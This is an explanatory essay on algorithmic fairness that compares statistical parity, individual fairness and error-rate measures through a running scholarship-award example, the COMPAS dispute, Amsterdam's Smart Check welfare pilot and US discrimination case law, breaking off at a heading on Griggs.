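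*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) starts from Rawls's view that social and economic background should not affect people's chances when they compete for positions. If opportunities were equal, statistical parity should hold, perhaps after allowing for some legitimate differences. While they are unequal, enforcing parity may be the best way to make them more equal. But Rawls's principle covers only access to positions, so this argument supports parity more clearly in university admissions than in, say, the distribution of discount vouchers.

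### Trusting the data or assuming that groups are equal

A gap in the data may also come from the measurement. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities an institution would like to base its decision on from the data it has. A university might want to admit people with "grit", meaning perseverance towards a goal, but it can't observe grit directly, so it has to use something like questionnaire answers.

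Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions about the unknown link between data and people's real qualities. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the data reflect those qualities closely. Under this assumption, a rule that treats people with similar data similarly will also treat people with similar qualities similarly. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups have almost the same spread of the qualities that matter, so a large gap between groups in the data must come from how the data were collected. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT worked differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability.

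They proved that if the groups really are almost equal, a rule that gives them almost the same spread of decisions adds little distortion between them, however badly the data represent the groups. This is a strong result for supporters of parity, because they don't have to know how the test went wrong. A rule that treats people with similar data similarly would carry the distortion in the data into its decisions.

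Friedler and colleagues point out that if the groups really differ, parity will give members of the better-performing group worse decisions than less skilled members of the other group. Similarly, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), equal outcomes may force a model to prefer individuals from one group even if the other group has much better prospects, which conflicts with treating all individuals equally.

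Among the four applicants, the two from well-funded schools average 75 on the raw score, and the two from poorly funded schools average 65. Anyone who assumes that the two groups are equally able on average will conclude that the test is off by 10 points, which is the disputed adjustment. If they trust the test instead, they will conclude that the groups differ in ability by 10 points. The scores are consistent with both conclusions, so which one a person draws depends on what they assume.

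The committee could look for other evidence, such as earlier winners' university marks. But people could also question whether those marks reflect ability equally well for both groups.

Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal". On this reading, the groups do differ in ability at the moment, but institutions should treat them as equal because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the local school. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but the moral argument differs because the first reading is a factual claim that could turn out to be false, while the second is a judgement about what should count.

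### When the cause of the gap matters

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) distinguishes these two readings by adding people's potential at birth. Families, schools and luck turn that potential into actual ability by adulthood, but they may do so unequally for different groups, which Hertweck and colleagues call "life's bias". Tests and records may then misrepresent that ability, which is measurement bias.

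An example from Reuben Binns about loans illustrates the difference between measurement bias and life's bias. Suppose records show that women have repaid less reliably than men. Lenders may have allowed men more delays without marking their records, which would be measurement bias. Or women may more often be single parents, which makes repayment harder. That would be life's bias. In both cases, people lose out because of something they aren't responsible for. That suggests treating the two kinds of bias alike and using parity to correct either.

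This would unite the committee members who support the 10 points for different reasons. The member who thinks the test is inaccurate objects to measurement bias, and the member who thinks the funding was unfair objects to life's bias.

But Hertweck and colleagues don't think all of life's bias is unjust. Parents in some cultures may read more bedtime stories to their children, and some philosophers hold that the resulting advantages are never unjust. Luck egalitarians think any inequality is unjust if the people affected aren't responsible for it. Even they could approve of a health service that spends more on a group with a higher inherited risk of a disease, although this treats groups differently. Whether a gap calls for parity therefore depends partly on a theory of justice, and people disagree about that too.

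This leads to a more careful rule: parity should be used if and only if the groups had equal potential and either measurement bias or injustice caused the gap. Hertweck and colleagues give a counterexample to each half of this rule.

The first example shows that an unjust gap between groups doesn't always call for equal rates. A severe disorder is more common in one group because discrimination has forced pregnant women in that group to live near polluting factories. A treatment before birth cures the disorder but causes monthly migraines, and a perfectly accurate test shows who needs it. The group near the factories will receive the treatment more often. Equalising the rates would mean withholding the cure from somebody who needs it or giving somebody migraines from a treatment they don't need, and nobody has any reason to want either.

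The example works because the treatment is good only for those who need it. Hertweck and colleagues reply that the same may be true of other things, since a student may be worse off at a university that is too demanding. But B and C both want the award and would benefit from the money, so each has a complaint if the other gets it. The example limits the rule but has little bearing on scarce goods that everybody wants.

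In the other example, rescuers send drones to save people from a flood. One group lives mostly in a dense city and the other mostly in its suburbs. Sending the drones wherever they will save the most people makes members of the city group ten times as likely to survive. No injustice caused the groups to live apart, but Hertweck and colleagues think it would still be fairer to make the survival rates more equal, balanced against the number of lives saved.

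People in the suburbs probably do have a complaint, but it isn't clear that equal survival rates between the two groups would resolve it. Suppose a few members of the suburban group live in the city. The rescuers could bring the groups' survival rates closer by saving those people first, while still leaving people in the suburbs to drown. A member of the city group who lived in the suburbs would have the same complaint as their neighbours. The complaint seems to depend on individuals needing rescue equally, whichever group they belong to.

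### Counting results when motives are hidden

People who support parity mainly as a check don't have to settle all this. A committee that chose the raw score to keep poorer students out may have the same minutes and marks as one that chose it in good faith. But anyone with a list of applicants and winners can see how each kind of school did. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) makes a similar point about algorithms, that criteria for outcomes are to some extent detached from bias in the data behind a decision.

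Parity also means that outsiders don't have to look for facts that stand in for the type of school, such as an applicant's district. As Dwork and colleagues observe, under parity no one can infer anything about a person's group from their result. Parity therefore limits the combined effect of all the stand-ins, including ones nobody has noticed.

They also describe an abuse that individual fairness can miss. In their example, a protected group makes up a tenth of the population, and a metric based on something like credit scores puts nine-tenths of the group in a low-credit category, along with an equal number of other people. A lender could send everyone in that category a hostile message instead of an ordinary loan offer. This would treat similar people similarly, yet out of 1,000 people, it would drive away 90 of the 100 in the protected group and only 90 of the other 900. Counting the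 remaining customers by group would reveal this disparity, which comparing similar individuals would miss.

Counting outcomes by group works only if somebody records which group each person belongs to and there are enough decisions to distinguish a pattern from chance. A more serious weakness is that if a committee knows outsiders will count its winners by school, it can get the numbers right while choosing the wrong people.

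### Four pairs of winners that satisfy parity

The six possible pairs of winners compare as follows.

| Winners | Satisfies parity? | Total raw score | Total adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | 150 | 160 |
| A and D | Yes | 140 | 150 |
| B and C | Yes | 140 | 150 |
| C and D | Yes | 130 | 140 |
| A and C | No | 150 | 150 |
| B and D | No | 130 | 150 |

Parity allows choosing C and D, the weakest pair on the adjusted score and joint weakest on the raw score. It rules out the pair A and C, which supporters of the raw score would be happy to choose. If C and D are chosen, A could reasonably complain about losing to C, who went to the same kind of school and did worse on the test, and B could say the same about D. Neither complaint has any basis in parity, because the totals for the two kinds of school are equal.

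Dwork and colleagues give three reasons why an institution might produce such a result. One is ignorance, which they discuss as "reduced utility". Suppose one community steers its most talented students into science and engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while everyone else does the opposite. An employer who doesn't know this and looks for economics backgrounds will hire the strongest people from the majority and the weaker ones from the community. It may hire from both groups at equal rates and still do badly by its own standards. In the awards example, this would be like choosing A and D.

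Another reason is malice. A committee that resents having to give awards to poorly funded schools could choose D over B, wait for D to struggle, and then argue that such students waste the money. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They mention reports of a milder version in which firms facing audits interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones. An institution may also give a group a bad record unintentionally, by picking its members at random instead of looking for qualified ones.

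The last is subset targeting, which is possible because parity for a whole group doesn't guarantee parity within it. Suppose 100 students apply for awards from each kind of school, and a committee gives 20 awards to each group. If half the applicants from poorly funded schools live in villages, the committee could give all 20 of that group's awards to the other half. An advertiser could similarly show an offer to equal shares of two groups, but choose people likely to want it in one group and people unlikely to want it in the other.

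As Dwork and colleagues argue, these examples show that parity isn't enough for fairness. A supporter can accept that and still think parity is necessary, just as a fair trial needs an unbiased judge but also needs evidence. The examples are a stronger objection to the claim that results are easy to check. To tell whether a committee chose B or D for good reasons, an outsider has to know which was the stronger applicant, and so still needs a way to compare individuals.

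### Which groups, compared with whom?

People can disagree about which groups matter, just as they disagree about who is similar, so parity does not avoid the argument as it was supposed to. Suppose A and D are girls and B and C are boys. If the committee wants equal rates by sex as well as by type of school, it can choose only A and B or C and D. Now suppose that A and B live in the north of the city and C and D in the south. No pair of winners gives equal rates by school, sex and district. With more awards, the committee could equalise rates across more groupings, but there are always more ways to divide people up, so it would still need a theory of which groups matter, as Cangiotti and Loi call for.

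The committee also has to choose whom to count. If half the applicants for ten awards come from poorly funded schools, equal success rates among applicants would give those schools five awards. But those schools teach four-fifths of the area's students, so they should get eight if the committee compares winners with all students. Counting only applicants leaves out students who never applied, some of whom may not have applied because they expected to lose.

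*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) notes that a group could do better than others in the recorded data and still be under-represented, if the data understate how well it really does. Someone who believed this about a group would consider even equal success rates unfair to it, and would want its rate to be higher.

Finally, the committee has to decide which differences to allow for. Few people would insist on equal rates if most of one group's applicants had left the form blank. A common refinement, conditional parity, requires equal rates only among people who are alike in certain legitimate respects. But the dispute over the 10 points affects who counts as alike, and therefore what parity requires. If the committee compares applicants with the same raw score, it must give B and C the same chance. If it compares those with the same adjusted score, it must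 give A and B the same chance, and C and D the same chance.

Parity without adjustment avoids that choice, but only by treating every difference between the groups as irrelevant. This is easier to defend for some groups and goods than for others. People who disagree about most other things might agree that a council should answer letters from rich and poor districts at the same rate. They are much less likely to agree that equal rates are right for bail, where people have disagreed about mistakes as well as decisions.

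### Equal decisions or equal mistakes

Error-rate parity requires a given kind of mistake to be equally common in every group. Its supporters argue that innocent people should run the same risk of a court wrongly treating them as guilty, whichever group they belong to. Cangiotti and Loi also build this idea into their definition of fairness between groups. Error-rate parity can conflict with making decisions at equal rates across groups. If 50% of one group and 30% of another will reoffend, a perfect tool makes no mistakes about either group, but it flags 50% of the first and 30% of the second.

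Both sides in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, could cite the principle of treating like cases alike. ProPublica compared defendants who later behaved alike, while the tool's defenders compared defendants with the same score. ProPublica found that the tool wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and more often mislabelled white defendants as low risk.

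The false positive rate is the share of people without a trait whom a tool wrongly flags as having it. Here, that means defendants who don't reoffend but whom the tool rates as high risk. It depends on three other numbers:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, and p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag. The formula holds because, for each person who doesn't reoffend, the group contains p/(1 − p) people who do. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of those reoffenders, and for every correct flag it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones.

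Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 for each of two groups of 300 defendants, whose base rates are 50% and 30%.

| | Group with a 50% base rate | Group with a 30% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, and the tool flags them | 105 | 63 |
| Reoffend, but the tool misses them | 45 | 27 |
| Don't reoffend, but the tool flags them | 70 | 42 |
| Don't reoffend, and the tool doesn't flag them | 80 | 168 |

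A flag means the same thing in both groups, since 60% of the people the tool flags reoffend. The tool also misses 30% of reoffenders in each. But it wrongly flags 70 of the 150 people in the first column who don't reoffend, or about 47%, and only 42 of the 210 in the second, or 20%. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy at one point divides the wrongly flagged by everyone the tool flags. That share is just 1 − PPV, which is 40% in both groups, so the conflict would disappear if this were the right definition.)

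The court can't adjust the tool to remove this difference without creating another. To lower the false positive rate to 20% for the group with the higher base rate while keeping the PPV at 0.6, the tool would have to miss 70% of that group's reoffenders instead of 30%. If the base rates differ, PPV, FPR and FNR can't all be equal across the groups unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, Alexandra Chouldechova published results of this kind, now known as the impossibility theorem.

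The theorem doesn't show which measure to give up. The philosopher Brian Hedden, whose work the Encyclopedia discusses, sides with the tool's defenders. He argues that a score must be the same evidence whatever a person's group, because otherwise the tool treats people differently on account of their group. Lily Hu replies that, unless the tool is perfectly accurate, a score that means the same for black and white defendants won't mean the same for every other group they belong to. So people who prefer equal predictive values have to choose which groups matter, just as supporters of equal outcomes do.

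Other philosophers think a tool is unfair when its makers care less about some groups. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King compare the ratio of wrongful flags to missed reoffenders across groups, and treat a difference as a sign of unequal concern. In the table, this ratio is about 1.6 for both groups (70 to 45, and 42 to 27), so the tool passes their test. Equalising the false positive rates as just described would change the first group's ratio to 30 to 105 and leave the second group's unchanged, so the tool would fail.

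Seth Lazar and Jake Stone ask whether the tool is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and whether someone could improve it without placing an unreasonable burden on others. The tool is correct for 62% of people in the first group and 77% in the second. On their view, if the first group is disadvantaged, the court has to find out whether better data would help before it can call the tool fair.

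In *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) interpret the impossibility results as a clash between value systems. That fits the COMPAS dispute well, since the two sides can disagree without either having made an arithmetic mistake. Ben Green and Lily Hu go further and deny that the results show fairness itself is impossible, because they concern only a few statistics proposed as measures of fairness.

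The theorem also takes the base rates as given, and rates based on arrests can mislead. If the police caught every reoffender in the first group but only three-fifths of those in the second, the true rate would be 50% in both. The groups would then be equal in the respect that matters, which is Friedler and colleagues' second assumption, and better records could remove the conflict. But if the rates really differ because one group grew up with worse schools and fewer jobs, better records would confirm the difference, and the court would still have to decide whether to take it into account.

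## Can a fair procedure and equal outcomes be had together?

A single decision could satisfy both people who care about procedure and people who care about results if it passed both their tests. In the awards example, choosing A and B gives each kind of school one award. It also treats like cases alike, provided the 10 points for applicants from poorly funded schools belong in the score. But C, who had the same raw score as B, can argue that they don't belong there. Some writers think the conflict between procedure and outcomes is less serious than it looks, while a recent theorem about groups that share a single choice suggests that it is real.

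### When unjust conditions shape the record

In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2022) argue that a procedure is unfair, whatever its results, if it counts people as alike while ignoring how injustice shaped their records. Their example is an American mortgage lender that uses a computer to predict who will fail to repay. The lender doesn't consider race or sex, its predictions are accurate, and everyone with the same predicted risk gets the same answer.

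One loan applicant is a single mother with gaps in her career because she had no affordable childcare. Two others are a couple in a district with underfunded schools and a polluting highway, where lenders once refused loans because of residents' race. All three really are likely to default, and the lender treats them the same as a fourth applicant who is also likely to default but hasn't suffered comparable injustice.

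Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that the injustice behind the first three applicants' risk is a relevant difference. Checking the computer's accuracy can't reveal this injustice, because it affects both the facts the computer uses, such as the applicant's district, and the risk it predicts. As long as conditions stay bad, the district will keep predicting default. Hiding a few facts from the computer doesn't solve this. American districts that lenders once avoided have more pavement and fewer trees, so even a neighbourhood's average temperature can reflect past discrimination.

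They call their alternative Wide Procedural Justice. When algorithms are used to make decisions in unjust societies, it requires decision-makers to consider how injustice makes people alike or different when comparing them. They must also question the computer's output, with the aim of reducing injustice. A loan officer who decides how to treat someone purely from a risk score, without asking whether the score is enough to decide the case, is guilty of "doxastic negligence", meaning carelessness about what to believe.

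A careful loan officer would consider options besides approving or refusing a loan, such as a different interest rate, and ask whether a refusal would hurt one applicant more than another. If the officer is reasonably sure that injustice has disadvantaged an applicant, that applicant should get better terms. If the officer is unsure, the applicant should get the benefit of the doubt while the officer finds out more.

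It is debatable whether this is still a procedural view. The requirements concern how people decide, and an officer could meet them and still refuse the loan. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach count the human response to a computer's output as part of the procedure, so rules about that response are procedural by their definition. But the second requirement includes an aim for the results. They also say that the fairness of an algorithmic procedure often depends on whether its results meet an independent standard of justice, and that decision-makers may sometimes treat unlike cases alike to get closer to that standard. They accept that a sceptic could adopt all their conclusions without calling them procedural.

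Wide Procedural Justice serves a particular view of just outcomes, so it isn't pure procedural justice in Rawls's terms, though it doesn't require equal success rates. It also isn't neutral in the awards dispute, because it starts from the claim that the funding gap is relevant to the decision. The committee member who says that the university didn't cause the gap denies that claim. Members who accept it still have to work out how many points the gap is worth. Giving B the benefit of the doubt is also harder to justify than giving it to a borrower, because C loses an award as a result.

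### One assumption behind two measures

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Reuben Binns argues that comparing individuals and comparing groups can express the same moral commitments. Suppose a university concludes that unfair obstacles lowered one group's SAT scores by an average of 100 points. It could equalise the groups' admission rates, or it could compare individuals but treat a score of 1500 from that group as similar to 1600 from the other. Both policies rest on the same belief about what caused the gap in scores.

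If the university believed instead that the gap came from people's own choices, it could compare individuals by raw score. It could also use a group measure called equal calibration, which requires predicted chances of success to be equally accurate for both groups.

| Assumed cause of the gap | Way of comparing individuals | Way of comparing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Raw scores | Equal calibration |
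| Unjust structures | Scores adjusted by group | Statistical parity |

According to Binns, the serious conflict is between the rows of this table, not its columns. The awards example fits this view. Every rule that satisfies the adjusted metric also gives the two kinds of school equal success rates, so a supporter of the adjusted score doesn't have to choose between similar treatment and parity.

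Still, two measures adopted for the same reason can permit different decisions. If the committee chooses A and D, it satisfies parity but violates the adjusted metric, because B is rejected despite being at distance 0 from A. Adding the same number of points to every score in a group can also equalise average scores without equalising admission rates, because if one group's scores are more spread out, more of its members may score above a high cutoff.

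The table also has no row for someone who thinks the schools are unjust but that an awards committee shouldn't try to make up for it. Binns recognises that people will disagree about how far a decision-maker is responsible for correcting inequality, and calls this question potentially even more politically fraught than what caused the inequality. B and C disagree mostly about this question. Binns improves the debate by letting people argue about causes and responsibilities instead of formulas, but they still have to resolve their disagreement.

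### Forcing parity while keeping most comparisons

A committee might accept the raw score as the best available measure and still want equal success rates. Dwork and colleagues designed a method, which they call "fair affirmative action", for this situation.

They explain the difficulty using the lender described earlier. Its low-credit category contains 90 of the 100 people in a protected group and 90 of the other 900 people, and its high-credit category contains everyone else. The lender advertises two loans, one on better terms.

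If people in the same category are at distance 0, they must all have the same chance of seeing the better offer. If that chance is p for the low category and q for the high one, the protected group's average chance is 0.9p + 0.1q, and everyone else's is 0.1p + 0.9q. These averages are equal only if p equals q. So a lender that has to satisfy both individual fairness and parity must give everyone the same chance, whatever their credit.

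Dwork and colleagues avoid this by requiring parity and keeping individual fairness within each group but relaxing it between groups. They note that this makes particular sense if comparisons across groups are less reliable than comparisons within them. In the awards dispute, only the comparisons across schools are contested.

The method has two steps.

1. A computer matches each member of the protected group with people in the other group. It may split a match, for example three-quarters to one person and one-quarter to another. The matches must be spread evenly over the other group, similar people must have similar matches, and the total distance must be as small as possible.
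2. The computer finds the best individually fair rule for the other group alone, counting the decision-maker's losses on the people matched to its members as well as on the members themselves. Each person in the protected group then gets the average of their matches' chances.

Matching the groups evenly guarantees that they have the same average chances. Dwork and colleagues also proved a limit on how far comparisons between groups can break the original formula. The largest violation in any such comparison for each protected person, averaged over all protected people, is no more than the average distance between protected people and their matches.

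Suppose the committee uses the raw metric for the four applicants and treats those from poorly funded schools as the protected group. B and D are 0.5 apart, so their matches can't differ completely. The committee can match B three-quarters to A and one-quarter to C, and match D one-quarter to A and three-quarters to C. A and C are also 0.5 apart, so the best rule gives them chances of ¾ and ¼. B and D get the weighted averages of those chances, which are ⅝ and ⅜.

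| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw metric, no parity | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Raw metric, forced parity | ¾ | ⅝ | ¼ | ⅜ |
| Adjusted metric, 20 points as a complete difference | ¾ | ¾ | ¼ | ¼ |

The two kinds of school now do equally well. Only one pair, B and C, breaks the raw metric, because their chances differ by ⅜ although their raw scores are the same. Matching B mainly with C and D mainly with A would give the same total distance, but D would then have a better chance than B. The method doesn't choose between these matchings, so a committee that wants to respect the order within each school has to break the tie itself.

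Alternatively, Dwork and colleagues suggest replacing the metric with the closest one that brings the groups together. They think it natural to keep the distances within each group and change only those between groups, so that the strongest people in one group count as similar to the strongest in the other. For the awards, this means treating B like A and D like C, which the adjusted score already does.

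The two approaches produce similar chances, as the last two rows show, but the committee has to explain them to C differently. With forced parity, it can admit that B and C are alike on the best measure it has, and say that equal success rates matter more than that similarity. If it adjusts the metric, it has to say that B and C were never alike. Someone who supports the raw score might accept the first explanation as a compromise, but could accept the second only by changing their mind about the score.

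Dwork and colleagues left open how to handle overlapping protected groups, so a committee that wanted parity by both school and sex could not rely on the two steps alone.

### Equal influence over a shared choice

Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, proved that giving people equal influence over a decision can be incompatible with equal or efficient outcomes. They study a group whose members repeatedly share a single choice. Each option rewards every member, but not necessarily by the same amount. (The "bandits" are slot machines, a traditional picture of choices with uncertain rewards.)

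Their definition of procedural fairness gives each member of a group of N control over an equal share, 1/N, of the probability. Members must place their shares on their own favourite option or options, and an option's chance of being chosen is the sum of the shares placed on it. If two flatmates prefer Italian food and a third prefers Thai, they should eat Italian two-thirds of the time.

Suppose the third flatmate gets a reward of 0.5 from Thai food and nothing from Italian, while the other two each get 1 from Italian and nothing from Thai. The proof uses a similar case.

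| Aim | Chance of Thai | Chance of Italian | Third flatmate's average reward | Average reward of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence | ⅓ | ⅔ | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Equal rewards | ⅔ | ⅓ | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Highest total reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No policy can achieve equal influence together with either of the other aims. Caiata and colleagues also compared equal influence with maximising Nash welfare, the product of everyone's rewards and a common compromise between a high total and an equal split. They found that neither policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the other on all of influence, equality and total reward.

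These results show that conflicts can occur, but not that they always do or that they are large. Across 7,776 artificial cases, policies with equal influence averaged 97% of the highest possible total reward and 0.98 out of 1 for equality. However, quite unequal outcomes can still get a high equality score. The first row of the table would score 0.83, although two flatmates get four times as much as the third. Policies designed for good outcomes did worse on influence, with average scores from 0.67 to 0.87, and most of them scored lower as members disagreed more.

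The definition of equal influence is also open to question. In another example from Caiata and colleagues, the first option gives one member 1 and the other 0, while the second gives them 0.99 and 1. Equal influence requires choosing each option half the time. Compared with always choosing the second option, this raises the first member's average reward by 0.005 and halves the other's. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they think representation is valuable in itself, but many people in the first member's position would probably give up their share of influence.

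Selecting people differs from making a shared choice because only the winners benefit. Suppose the four applicants are the members, the options are the six possible pairs of winners, and each applicant wants only to win. An equal lottery would then achieve all three aims, giving everyone enough influence and the same chance while handing out both awards. But the conflict disappears only because the definition ignores merit, and would guarantee D at least a ¼ chance of an award whatever D scored.

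The result applies more directly to choosing the scoring rule, since one rule covers everybody. Suppose the four applicants have equal influence over which score the committee uses. B favours the adjusted score, C favours the raw score, and A and D do equally well under either. C's quarter of the probability must go to the raw score, so the committee can use the adjusted score at most three-quarters of the time. Picking the top scorers gives applicants from the two kinds of school equal chances only under the adjusted score, so parity would require the committee to use it every time.

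That conflict between a fair say and equal outcomes is real, but it depends on a narrow definition of a fair say. Few institutions choose their rules by lot, and the definition leaves out hearings, reasons and appeals. A committee that met Daniels and Sabin's four conditions could adopt the adjusted score permanently.

### Amsterdam's attempt to have both

Amsterdam spent several years trying to build a welfare system that was fair in its inputs, development and results. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated it together. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical analysis.

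When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing a computer model called Smart Check to take over this first check. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems with a larger share of them. It also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal in which the government, using an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child benefit fraud.

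Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, including their assets, their previous benefits and how many addresses they had on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, although it admitted that investigators' judgements about which cases deserved attention were partly subjective.

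For outcomes, the city wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of each group's applicants, because it was worried about the burden of needless investigations. It didn't aim to flag every group at the same overall rate. Lighthouse Reports compared the share wrongly flagged with other measures for the city's first model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
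| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city's own measure has a weakness too. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones had done nothing that needed investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, the city would have met its goal, but a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing that needed investigating would still have had about a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

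The first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among cases that didn't, it did the reverse. The new weights weakened the link between nationality and suspicion that the model could learn from the other facts. The city therefore used nationality to train the model but kept it out of the model's inputs.

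In tests on past applications, the reweighting almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's measure. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The impossibility theorem from the COMPAS dispute rules out equality on every measure at once when base rates differ, but it doesn't imply that every improvement on one measure must make another worse. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in calling such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

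### What went wrong in the pilot

The city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications in the summer of 2023. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

The figure for women is uncertain because the pilot was small. If there were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher would mean about 18 more women, a difference that chance could easily produce. The increase in investigations is easier to explain than the reversal of the bias. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the city had set the threshold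 for flagging people too low, which would have been easy to correct.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model that showed enormous bias. Some of the team wanted about another year to improve it, but according to the Pulitzer Center, the project manager accepted that the city couldn't say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

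The unequal rates of wrongful flags were a failure of outcomes by the city's own standard. The extra investigations were also a bad outcome, but the problem was effectiveness, and they would have been bad even if they had affected every group equally. The subjective judgements in the training data were a weakness in how the city applied its rules. If past investigators labelled similar applications differently, the model could learn their inconsistency.

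The most serious procedural complaint was about who made the rules. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer facts and to drop age. But in March 2022 the Participation Council called for an end to the experiment, saying that it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that using an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city carried on, and told its elected council about the pilot only in March 2023, after years of work.

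The Participation Council was therefore heard and had some influence, but it had no power over whether the project should exist. Whether that was unfair depends on what a fair say requires. Elected officials can reasonably overrule an advisory group, but the elected council had little chance to debate the plan before the city tested it on real people. Better results would not have met the Participation Council's objection either, because it objected to the system's purpose. A perfectly equal model would still have scored every applicant to find a small number of fraudsters.

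The city did well on other procedural tests. It published details of the model, gave journalists several versions of it, ran their tests on its own records, and stopped when the results were bad. This openness let outsiders see how unequal the outcomes were, though it didn't make them equal.

According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the whole project ended in autumn 2024. Appeals alone might not have won over the people the project was meant to assess. In research described in Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal increased benefit recipients' trust only slightly and didn't overcome their basic opposition to AI in welfare decisions.

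After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that they, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to the old process was also a decision, and that it had its own biases. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the caseworkers' process was discriminatory and added that the council had always said so.

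## How does discrimination law choose between the two?

US discrimination law uses both approaches. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens one group more without adequate justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets employees sue over either. Disparate treatment claims often depend on comparing individuals, while disparate impact claims start by comparing groups.

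Courts have to decide discrimination cases even when philosophers disagree about who is similar. Judges and legislators often handle this by specifying which side has to prove what.

### Who counts as similarly situated

Few employers admit to turning someone down because of race, so people who sue usually need indirect evidence. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), a company refused to rehire Percy Green, a black mechanic who had joined a protest that blocked the roads to its plant. The Supreme Court accepted that the company could refuse for that reason, but said that evidence that it had kept or rehired white employees after comparably serious conduct would be especially relevant. Lawyers call such employees comparators, and courts commonly ask whether they were "similarly situated" to the person suing.

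A claim can fail before trial because no comparator is similar enough. In 2010, Union City, Georgia, dismissed Jacqueline Lewis, a black police detective. Her doctor had advised against the Taser shock that the city's training required, because she had previously had a heart attack. The city later gave two white male officers who failed fitness tests 90 days to remedy the problem. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that comparators must be alike "in all material respects". It found that the two officers did not meet this standard, partly because they could remedy their problems and Lewis apparently couldn't. Her case survived only because a smaller panel of the same court found enough other evidence of discrimination.

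Sometimes each side compares the worker to a different group. UPS expected its drivers to lift up to 70 pounds, but Peggy Young's doctor told her to lift no more than 20 while she was pregnant. UPS gave lighter work to drivers who had been hurt on the job, but not to those hurt elsewhere. Young's ability to lift was similar to the first group's, but her limit, like the second group's, did not come from an injury at work. A federal statute required employers to treat pregnant women the same as others "similar in their ability or inability to work", but the two sides disagreed about who those others were.

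A lower court compared Young with drivers hurt off the job, and she lost. In *Young v. United Parcel Service* (2015), the Supreme Court revived her case but adopted neither side's comparison in full. The Court let her argue that the policy heavily burdened pregnant workers without a strong reason. Congress later made the comparison much less important by passing the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act. As Constangy's *The Big Ten* explains, employers now have to make reasonable accommodations for pregnancy, even if treating pregnant workers like others would not require them.

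### Griggs and the three steps

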